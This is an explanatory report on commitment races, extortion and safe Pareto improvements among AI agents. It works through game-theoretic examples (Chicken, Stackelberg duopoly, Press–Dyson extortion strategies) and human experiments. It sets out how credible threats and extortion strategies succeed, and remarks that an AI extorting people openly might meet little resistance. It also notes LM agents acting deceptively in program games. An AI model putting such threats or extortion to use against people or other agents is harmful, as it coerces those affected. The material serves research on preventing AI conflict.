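# Commitment Races, Extortion and Safe Pareto Improvements among AI Agents

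## Commitment and bargaining: the basic ideas

Two AI systems have to divide a resource. Each can build a successor that is locked into demanding 60% and hand the negotiation over to it. Each can check what the other has done, but only after a delay. Both build their successors before learning what the other's will demand, so two agents that cannot back down end up demanding 120% of the resource between them. The case comes from the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.

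A commitment is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour. Bargainers make commitments because an agent that visibly cannot give way can often force the other side to do so. If several agents reason like this, each has a motive to bind itself before it learns about the others, a situation usually called a commitment race. Commitment also makes extortion possible, since a threat works only if the target expects the threatener to carry it out. Among the proposed remedies, safe Pareto improvements have drawn the most formal work. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

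### Games and their equilibria

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The simplest way to represent such a situation is the table form, or normal form, which lists each player's possible actions and every player's payoff for each combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously, or at least without seeing one another's choices, as do the two AI systems above. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the form to John von Neumann, who in 1928 reduced games with many moves to a single stage in which each player picks a complete strategy.

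This report uses Symmetric Chicken as an example throughout. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can Dare (keep going) or Swerve. The payoffs come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
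| Player 1: Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The two payoffs add up to 6 in every cell except the collision, where they add up to −18. So if the players avoid a crash, their choices affect only how the 6 is divided between them.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Chicken, the best response to a player who Dares is to Swerve, for a payoff of 1 instead of −9, and the best response to a player who Swerves is to Dare, for 5 instead of 3. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are all best responses to each other, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria that involve no chance, one in which Player 1 Dares and Player 2 Swerves, and one in which the roles are reversed. Both players swerving is not an equilibrium, though it may look like the fair outcome, because either player could gain 2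 points by daring while the other swerves.

There is one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. It makes sense for a player to randomise only if the actions it mixes pay equally well on average, and that condition is enough to find the probabilities. Suppose Player 2 Dares with probability p. Player 1 then expects:

- from Dare, −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p
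- from Swerve, 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

The two are equal when 12p = 2, so p = 1/6. The game is symmetric, so Player 1 also dares with probability 1/6. Each player then expects 3 − 2/6 = 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 2.8% of the time. Their joint expected payoff is 16/3, which is 2/3 less than 6. The entire shortfall comes from the crash, which loses 24 points one time in 36.

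So the game has three equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players will reach. An equilibrium is stable once everyone expects it. How the players come to expect the same one is a separate problem, called equilibrium selection. If each player expects its own favourite equilibrium, both Dare and both get −9.

The gap matters when somebody proposes a deal, such as tossing a coin and letting the winner Dare while the loser Swerves. This deal is worth 3 to each player in expectation. A player who expected the mixed equilibrium, worth 8/3, should accept it, but one who expected to Dare against a swerving opponent and get 5 should refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if both players are this optimistic, neither will see any benefit in the deal. Asking the players what they expect may not help, since each has a reason to claim that it was going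 to Dare, whatever it believes.

Some games leave less room for this kind of dispute. One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. There is therefore wide agreement that both would defect by default, so a binding joint promise to cooperate is clearly good for both.

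In Chicken, neither action dominates the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also use a variant, Chicken with Concede, that gives Player 2 a further action worth 8 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2 regardless of what Player 1 does. Swerve always gives Player 2 at least 1, so it strictly dominates Concede. An analyst can therefore remove Concede from the table, even though it leads to a higher total payoff than any outcome in ordinary Chicken. Removing one action sometimes leaves another dominated in the smaller table, and the analyst can repeat the process until no dominated actions remain. Proofs about safe Pareto improvements typically assume that this repeated elimination does not change how the players play, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) makes explicit.

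A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. In Chicken, any move away from the collision is a Pareto improvement, but a move between any two of the other cells is not, because one player gains and the other loses. A reliable agreement that both will Swerve would be a Pareto improvement on the mixed equilibrium, since it would raise each player's expected payoff from 8/3 to 3. But compared with the equilibrium in which Player 1 Dares and Player 2 Swerves, the same agreement would leave Player 1 two points worse off. Whether a deal benefits everyone therefore depends on what would have happened without it, and the players may be unable to agree on that.

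### Dividing a pie

The other recurring example is closer to ordinary bargaining. Two players each name a share of a pie. Both get what they asked for if the shares add up to no more than the whole pie, and otherwise both get nothing.

The best response to any demand below 100% is to ask for exactly the remainder, so a player facing a demand of 60% does best by asking for 40%. Every exact division, from 99–1 to 1–99, is therefore an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole pie, because a player who faces that demand gets nothing whatever it asks for.

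If the only possible demands are 60% and 40%, the game has much the same structure as Chicken. If both players demand 60%, they get nothing. If one demands 60% and the other 40%, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40%, each gets 40% and the rest is wasted. There is again a mixed equilibrium, in which each player demands 60% with probability 1/3. Both demands then yield 40% on average, because a demand of 40% always succeeds and a demand of 60% succeeds only when the other player demands 40%, which happens two-thirds of the time. Both players end up with nothing one time in nine, and on average each gets no more than it could have guaranteed by demanding 40%.

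The economist Thomas Schelling described this indeterminacy in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which set aside the search for mutually profitable adjustments and concentrated on the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. In that part, a range of outcomes is better for both sides than no agreement. At any point in the range, at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it, so there is "no resting place." Each side concedes only if it thinks the other will not, and each knows the other is reasoning in the same way.

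### Commitment and credibility

People still reach bargains, and Schelling looked for the explanation in the tactics they use. The tactics that interested him involve a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", or a commitment. Many writers say "precommitment" to stress that the agent binds itself before the interaction begins. Commitments include contracts and vows, and the Center on Long-Term Risk also counts changes an agent makes to its own values or to how it makes decisions. Locking a successor into a demand is also a commitment.

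A commitment influences other people's choices only if they know of it and believe it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems treats credibility as the question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Suppose that Player 1 in Chicken announces that it will Dare. If Player 2 Dares anyway, Player 1 gets 1 by swerving and −9 by Daring, so the announcement alone gives Player 2 little reason to yield. Player 2 can make the same announcement just as easily. To be credible, Player 1 would have to make swerving impossible, or worse for itself than a crash, and let Player 2 see that it had done so.

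Whether an agent is bound is separate from whether others believe it is. An agent with a reputation for stubbornness may win concessions without having bound itself to anything. If an agent binds itself completely but no one knows, then, as Schelling observed, it has given up its flexibility for no gain. Both systems in the 60% case are in that position until the delay in checking ends.

A commitment can also be conditional, meaning that what a player commits to do depends on what others do or have committed to. Threats take this form. In one of Schelling's two-player games, a player who wants to deter the other from moving cannot do so by fixing its own action in advance. It has to commit to one action if the other player moves and a different one if the other player does not.

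Such rules can also support cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other has committed to this same strategy. Two such agents both cooperate, even though defection dominates in the game without commitments. Program games, in which players submit programs that can read one another, formalize this idea. An agent in the 60% case might likewise commit to a demand that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one, although the other side may push harder if it can see that the demand will lapse.

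### Why AI systems might commit more firmly than people

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that most methods are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. A negotiator who stakes their reputation on a demand needs a public that will learn both the opening offer and the final outcome. If a negotiator promises to pay a third party a penalty for conceding, the other side may pay that party to cancel the promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that legal contracts leave cases unspecified and are costly to enforce, while reputation works only when the parties are patient and can monitor one another accurately.

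In one of Schelling's methods, a principal sends an agent to the talks with instructions that the agent cannot change and the other side can see. With human agents, this takes special arrangements, such as a messenger too far away to be recalled or a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI systems might do this routinely by deploying subagents with fixed instructions that others can audit.

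Part of the reason is that software can be edited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that training can efficiently update an artificial agent's parameters and that its components can be rewritten and recombined almost arbitrarily. The report is discussing how quickly such agents adapt, but the same point applies to commitment. A human negotiator can only resolve to be stubborn and hope the resolve lasts, whereas a developer, or a system that designs its own successor, could build in a disposition to insist or to refuse.

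Software can also be copied exactly, so the other side could in principle run a copy and watch how it answers different offers. They could learn much more this way than by questioning a person. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points to cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware and "smart contracts" (programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically) as technical means of enforcement. With these, parties can delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines, including ones that depend on the state of the world, and may not need a central authority to enforce them.

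But a promise written in code is not very credible if the code's owner can edit it again. *Conditional Recall* raises this problem and also notes that the other party may be unable to inspect all of the code. Something has to prevent further changes, such as hardware, a contract or an audience, and relying on a contract or an audience brings back the problems that Schelling listed.

Inspection may also reveal less than it seems to. Anyone who has a neural network's file can read the numbers in it, but it is hard to tell from them what the system will do in a negotiation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely in a conflict between AI and humans, and that the information failures arise partly because AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AI systems might interpret each other better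 than people can interpret either of them, but that is a further assumption.

The claim that AI systems will commit more firmly than people is an expectation about future systems, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says only that powerful AIs "might be able to" make credible commitments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still describes achieving credible, robust cooperation that is safe from exploitation as a central challenge for agents that can read or simulate each other's programs. Early constructions for such cooperation worked only when the two programs matched exactly. The paper also cites experiments in which language-model agents playing games of this kind behaved cooperatively in some cases and deceptively in others.

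## How an early commitment wins a bargain

Suppose Player 1 in Symmetric Chicken pulls out the steering wheel before the cars set off, while Player 2 watches. Player 1 can no longer Swerve, so one row of the payoff table disappears. Player 2 now gets −9 from crashing or 1 from swerving, so it swerves, and Player 1 gets 5. Each player's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium was 8/3, so the commitment raises Player 1's payoff by 7/3 and lowers Player 2's by 5/3.

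The payoffs in the remaining row have not changed. Yielding became Player 2's best response because it learned that Player 1 had given up one of its own options. A player can also commit without physically removing an option. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, count as commitments both an army burning the bridge behind it and a president publicly promising to veto a bill, which makes backing down too damaging.

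When two players divide a pie, the one who commits first can take almost all of it. If Player 1 locks in a demand for 99%, Player 2 gets 1% by asking for 1% and nothing by asking for more. Player 1 should demand slightly less than the whole pie, so that Player 2 still gains something by accepting.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off, so he prefers to walk away, and he can prove this to the seller by showing the bet. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale then has to accept. Any forfeit above $4,000 would work, since the buyer could never gain more than that by paying over $16,000.

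### Schelling's strategic moves

The essay's general claim is that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, then repeatedly saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued with a new preface by Schelling (1980). The book introduced the term "strategic move" for a commitment, conditional or not, that a player makes to change what the other player expects.

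Schelling compares commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about accidents. If two parties could both have prevented a collision but one lost that ability earlier, the other had the last clear chance to avoid it. A bargainer who commits leaves the other side with this last chance. Union officials can do this by persuading their members, before wage talks, that accepting anything under $2 an hour would prove the negotiators incompetent. Management then faces a strike that the officials cannot call off. A government agency can do the same by spending its annual budget so early in the year that the legislature has little choice but to grant more.

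Being hard to reach can also help. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a signature binds the sender at once but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If one of them cannot receive mail, no letter can deter that person from signing a demand. If the other person knows this, they have to hold back. Otherwise, the unreachable person has no advantage, and both may sign incompatible demands.

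A principal can commit by delegating to someone with different incentives, even without giving the delegate fixed instructions. In Schelling's car insurance example, a driver's threat to sue over a small claim is not very convincing, because suing costs more than it is worth. An insurance company has a reputation to protect in later cases, so the other side expects it to go to court. *The Strategy of Conflict* extends the point to a government that openly hands authority to a military commander whose motives everybody knows.

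### Leader and follower in a duopoly

In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed the advantage of moving first in a market with two firms. A linear example shows the size of this advantage. Two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price equals 120 minus their total output.

If the firms choose their quantities simultaneously, the first firm earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. Likewise, the second firm earns the most at q₂ = (120 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 40, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium.

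Now let the first firm commit to a quantity that the second firm sees before choosing its own. The leader knows the follower will produce (120 − q₁)/2. The leader's profit is then q₁(120 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 60. The follower then produces 30.

| | Simultaneous choice | First firm leads |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's quantity | 40 | 60 |
| Second firm's quantity | 40 | 30 |
| Price | 40 | 30 |
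| First firm's profit | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Second firm's profit | 1,600 | 900 |

The leader gains 200 and the follower loses 700, so the firms together earn less than before, while their customers pay less. In Chicken, the committer gained without a crash, and the two players' total payoff rose slightly. Commitment can therefore benefit the party that makes it whether or not it increases the combined payoff.

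A firm can get the same result without a head start if it delegates. If both firms choose simultaneously, but the first firm's owner has hired a manager to maximise profit plus a bonus of 30 per unit sold, and the rival has seen the contract, the manager's best quantity is (150 − q₂)/2 instead of (120 − q₂)/2. The rival's formula is unchanged, so the quantities are again 60 and 30. The larger quantity is believable because the bonus makes the manager want to sell more than would maximise profit. The owner earns 1,800 before paying the manager, and can lower the manager's base salary to recover the bonus.

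### The other side must observe it

All these examples assume that the second party sees exactly what the first has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in this observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has the following payoffs, with the leader's listed first and the actions renamed.

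| | Follower: Yield | Follower: Stand |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Push | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: Relax | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets more from Relax than from Push whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to Relax is to Stand, so each gets 4 if they choose simultaneously. If the follower can see the leader's choice before choosing, the leader does better to Push, because the follower then Yields and the leader gets 5.

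Now suppose that the follower sees the leader's action correctly 99% of the time and sees the wrong action 1% of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always Pushes. If there were, the follower would expect the leader to Push, so it would treat any sighting of Relax as an error and Yield anyway. But if the follower Yields whatever it sees, the leader would rather Relax and get 6. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the leader Relaxes and the follower Stands and ignores the signal, just as if nobody had been able to commit. The same argument holds if the observation fails one time in a million.

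Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. With 99% accuracy, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader Pushes 99% of the time. The follower always Yields when it sees Push, and Yields about 49% of the time when it sees Relax. The leader's occasional Relax gives the follower a reason to respond to what it sees, because an observation of Relax is as likely to be right as wrong. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99, almost as much as it would get if the follower could see its move perfectly. Turocy found that such an equilibrium exists when the observation is at least 75% accurate.

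The game then has several equilibria, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the equilibrium close to full commitment. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) simulated how players might learn or evolve. Almost all the processes they studied allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage.

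In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students in Berlin play a similar game. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Under Bagwell's pure equilibrium, hardly anyone would commit, so the results favour van Damme and Hurkens. But the students learned between rounds how followers reacted. Two agents that meet only once are in a situation closer to the first round, when only about a third of the leaders committed under 10% noise.

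A similar puzzle arises if the follower can observe the leader's action accurately but must pay to do so. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to find out. The leader's advantage returns in models where the players are not perfectly rational.

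*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues that the weak point in both results is the assumption that the follower is certain of the leader's choice before looking. Real followers have at least some doubt about a leader's preferences or rationality, so they gain something by looking. The paper also works out a case in which the leader doesn't know whether the follower can see its choice. The leader gets 7 from committing if the follower gives way. If the follower expects the commitment and gives way even when it sees nothing, the leader is tempted not to commit, which would bring it 10 against a follower that cannot see and 6 against one that can. If p is the probability that the follower can see, not committing is worth 10 − 4p on average, which is no more than 7 when p is at least 3/4. Commitment therefore survives here if the follower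 is likely enough to be able to see, even if nobody is certain that it can.

### It must be costly to take back

The leader in the duopoly has a reason to go back on its decision. Once the follower has settled on 30, the leader's most profitable quantity is 45, which would earn it 2,025 instead of 1,800. A follower that expects the leader to cut its output later has no reason to produce only 30. The commitment works only if the leader cannot revise it, or would lose too much by doing so.

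Most real commitments can be broken, but at a cost. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) studies two bargainers who each announce the share of a cake they want and can later back down at a cost. If the shares add up to more than the cake, the bargainers settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. Under certain assumptions about the costs, there is a single equilibrium, in which a bargainer's share rises with their marginal cost of revoking, meaning the cost of conceding a little more.

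In the simplest case, each percentage point a player retreats from its demand carries a constant penalty, equivalent to losing k further points of cake, so a one-point concession is as bad as losing 1 + k points. The Nash solution balances these losses against what each player holds, and the equilibrium shares are proportional to 1 + k. Two players with no penalty for retreating get half each. If k is 3 for one player and 1 for the other, the shares are in the ratio 4 to 2, so the first gets two-thirds. If k is 9 for the first and 0 for the second, the first gets 10/11, or about 91%. As one player's penalty grows without limit, its share approaches the whole cake, as with a perfectly locked demand.

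The wording of a commitment often determines how hard it is to abandon. Schelling thought it hard to believe in a firm commitment to a wage of exactly $2.07½, since $2.02¼ would seem to do just as well. A principle that produces the same figure, such as profit sharing, is easier to defend because giving it up also weakens it in later disputes. An opponent can weaken a commitment by finding an ambiguity in it. If "productivity" has several meanings, a negotiator who pledged to link wages to productivity can accept less without visibly breaking the pledge.

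The size of the demand also affects how firmly the other side holds out. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024), each player's ability to commit depends on what the players have demanded.

### The other side must respond to incentives

A commitment changes the other party's best response, but some parties don't play it. They may misunderstand the situation or prefer to punish whoever put them in it. Schelling notes that the trick with the house fails if the seller is angry enough to refuse out of spite. In Huck and Müller's version without noise, 2 of the 17 followers who faced a committed leader in the second round gave up some of their own payment to deny the leader its preferred outcome. One of them did so again in every later round.

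In Chicken, such an opponent greatly lowers the committed driver's payoff. Let q be the probability that the other driver Dares even though the committed driver cannot swerve. The committed driver's expected payoff is 5 − 14q, which is less than the 8/3 of the mixed equilibrium once q exceeds 1/6. The result is the same whether the other driver is stubborn, has failed to notice the missing steering wheel, or has removed its own. In the duopoly, a follower that insists on producing 40 against the leader's 60 gives up only 100 of its own profit but leaves the leader with 1,200, less than the leader would have earned without committing.

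Sometimes the other party responds to incentives, but the commitment doesn't change those incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a player who commits in advance to cooperating unconditionally only makes itself easier to exploit.

### When it is better to move second

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from Player 2 if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. If Player 1 visibly commits to heads, Player 2 shows tails and wins. Here a player who commits early shows the other how to win, so both would rather wait.

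Revealing which side it will show hurts Player 1. It could safely reveal that it will choose by tossing a fair coin, because Player 2 then wins half the time whichever side it picks. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove a general version for two-player games in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. If the leader can commit to probabilities, and the follower sees the probabilities but not the draw, the leader does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. Security researchers' models of patrols have this structure. Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that an attacker can watch the defender many times and learn how often it covers each target, but must act before seeing what the defender does that day.

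### Agents that can read each other's code

Code is well suited to commitments to randomize. Someone who reads a program can learn the probabilities it uses but can't predict its choice, provided the program makes the random draw only when it runs. If the program always shows heads, or takes its random numbers from a seed that its opponent can read, an opponent who reads the code can beat it at matching pennies every time.

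Inspection will often be partial. Conitzer studies games in which the follower can observe only some aspects of the leader's behaviour, and an agent with readable negotiating code may still have an operator who can override it unseen. The 75% thresholds in the examples above depend on their particular payoffs, so they are a poor guide to how accurate an inspection of real software would have to be, though they suggest that it need not be perfect. The requirement is stricter in Chicken. If a driver who misses the commitment is sure to Dare, the committed driver does better than in the mixed equilibrium only if the other driver notices the commitment with a probability above 5/6.

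Making a program's code readable also gains its owner little if the owner can easily edit the code to back down. In Muthoo's model, each side's bargaining share depends on how much it would lose by backing down.

Being able to read the other side's code can be a disadvantage. In the duopoly, the follower earns 900 if the leader knows that the follower will see its quantity, and 1,600 if both know that the follower can't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute the loss to the leader's knowledge that the follower is informed, rather than to the information itself. The follower can't easily avoid this loss by promising not to look, because looking is in the follower's interest once the leader has moved. An agent would have to be unable to read the other's code, or have a policy that ignores what it reads, and the other agent would have to know this before committing.

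## Extortion, and committing in advance not to give in

A threat is a commitment to harm another party unless that party meets a demand, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Extortion is the use of threats to get something. Suppose a threatener demands a concession that would raise its own payoff by 4 and lower the target's by 4. If the target refuses, the threatener can do damage that lowers the target's payoff by 9 and its own by 1.

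| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target concedes | 4 | −4 |
| Target refuses, threatener does the damage | −1 | −9 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

A threatener that hasn't committed to carrying out this threat does better to back down once the target refuses, because doing the damage would reduce its payoff by 1. A target that works this out will refuse.

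If the threatener has visibly bound itself to do the damage after a refusal, the last row disappears. The target now loses 4 by conceding and 9 by refusing, so it concedes, and the threatener gets its 4 without having to do the damage.

Some targets will refuse anyway. If the target concedes with probability q, the threatener expects to gain 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1, so the threat is worth making only if the target concedes more than one time in five. This threshold is low because the threatener loses only 1 by doing the damage. If the threatener lost 16 instead, the target would have to concede more than four times in five.

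The target can do better by conceding even if it isn't certain that the threatener is bound. It loses 4 if it concedes and 9 if the damage is done, so conceding is better whenever it thinks the chance of the damage is above 4/9 (9 × 4/9 = 4). A threatener that can make the target believe the chance is that high can profit from a bluff.

### Threats that carry only a risk

A threatener can also commit to doing the damage only with some probability. If that probability is one half, a target that refuses loses 4.5 on average, which is still more than the 4 it would lose by conceding. The threatener now loses only 0.5 on average when the target refuses, so it gains on average from making the threat if the target concedes more than one time in nine.

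Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* discusses threats to create a risk of harm rather than cause it for certain. They are useful to a threatener whose only weapon is far too large for the demand. Suppose the target would lose 900 and the threatener 100 if the weapon were used. Threatening to use it for certain if the target refuses is worthwhile only if the target concedes more than 96% of the time. Threatening a 1% risk of using it has expected losses of 9 and 1, as in the original example, so it is worthwhile if the target concedes more than 20% of the time.

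These threats can also be easier to believe. A government that moves troops up to a disputed border creates some risk of a war that nobody chooses. The other side only has to believe in that risk, not that the government would later start a ruinous war on purpose. But the risks add up if the target keeps refusing. After ten refusals that each carry a 1% risk, the chance that the damage has happened is almost 10%.

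### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Extortion is possible without an explicit threat if the parties meet repeatedly. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force a fixed, unequal relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. In the paper's main example, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

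A player's surplus is its score minus 1, the score each player gets when both defect. An extorter with a factor of 3 ensures that its average surplus is three times its opponent's. It needs to remember only the previous round. After each round, it subtracts three times the opponent's surplus from its own and divides the result by 26. It adds this number to 1 if it just cooperated, or to 0 if it just defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next round.

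| Last round (extorter, opponent) | Extorter's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Difference | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over many rounds, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so these shifts cancel out. Each shift is a fixed fraction of the difference between the extorter's surplus and three times the opponent's, so that difference must also average zero. The extorter's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the opponent's. This holds whatever strategy the opponent uses, even one with a longer memory.

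The opponent can still choose how large the two surpluses are.

| Opponent's behaviour | Extorter's average score | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent that cares only about its own score should therefore always cooperate, although the extorter will cooperate in only 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent's 1.91 is far below the 3 it would get from a partner that also always cooperated. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that adjusted their strategies in small steps to raise their own scores, against an extorter with a factor of 5. Every run ended with the extorter at its maximum of 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59. A larger extortion factor gives the opponent less reason to cooperate, and as the factor grows without limit, the opponent's best score falls towards 1.

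An opponent that understands it is being extorted can instead defect, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extorter will lower its factor. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The opponent gains nothing by resisting if the extorter has fixed its strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch".

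When two such extorters play each other, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. Each surplus must therefore be nine times itself, so both are zero. Both players end up with 1, as if they had always defected.

### How extorters fare against populations and people

An extorter never does worse than its opponent, but it may still do worse than players who extort nobody. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament between strategies for the repeated game. Dyson discussed the tournament in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). The extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score. A generous strategy built on the same mathematics won few matches but had a high total score.

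Extortion also becomes less successful as it spreads through a population where players copy whoever does well, because extorters then meet each other more often and hold each other to zero surplus. In simulations of this process, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that selection stopped favouring extortion once the population had more than about ten members. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013), selection favoured generous strategies, which, like extortion, tie the two players' scores together, but let the opponent do at least as well as the player.

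The result changes if extorters and their targets belong to separate populations, because extorters then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live in them. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them, and in one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Adapting slowly worked as a commitment because the hosts kept to their strategy long enough for the microbes to adjust to it.

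People are less compliant than the simulated opponents. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous computer program, without being told that they were facing a program. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, but the students cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, against 67.7% with the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with a strong extorter lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the extorter 2.9 cents.

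Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that students in the earlier experiment had too little time to learn, or resented what they took to be a selfish person. They ran a similar experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew that their opponent was a program. Extortion did better than generosity only when the game lasted 500 rounds and the students knew they were playing a program, averaging 2.943 per round against 2.263. In the last 60 rounds of those games, the extortionate program averaged 3.127, more than it would have got from constant mutual cooperation. Given enough time, people gave in to a machine when they would probably have gone on punishing a person. An AI system that extorts people openly might therefore meet less resistance than a human would,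 though the students were playing for small sums.

In these experiments the extorter was a program that could not change its strategy. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in other games their attempts ended cooperation. Unequal power also helps extorters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could occasionally replace one of the others. Of the 29 people in this position, 13 became extorters. They earned 27.1 cents per round, while those who did not extort earned 22.1. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

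### Committing to refuse

A target can also use commitment. If the target in the first example has visibly committed to refusing, the threatener expects to lose 1 by threatening, so it does better not to threaten. If the commitment works, the target loses nothing by making it, because it never has to act on it.

*Outlearning extortioners* applies this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter scores lower the larger the share it demands. An extorter that adapts to maximise its own score therefore ends up offering a fair split. Press and Dyson's result is the reverse, because there the extorter keeps its strategy fixed and the other player adapts.

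Refusal fails if the threatener locked in its threat before it could see the target's commitment. If the target is also bound to refuse, the threatener carries out the threat and the two lose 10 between them. Each side would have done better if it had committed first and the other had noticed in time, which is how a commitment race starts.

A commitment not to give in also fails to deter a threatener that ignores the prospect of refusal, perhaps because it misjudges its targets, enjoys doing harm or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players received a bonus for outscoring their partners. These players profited from extortion and kept using it when their partners punished them. A player who gains from the other's loss has less to fear from a refusal that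 hurts both.

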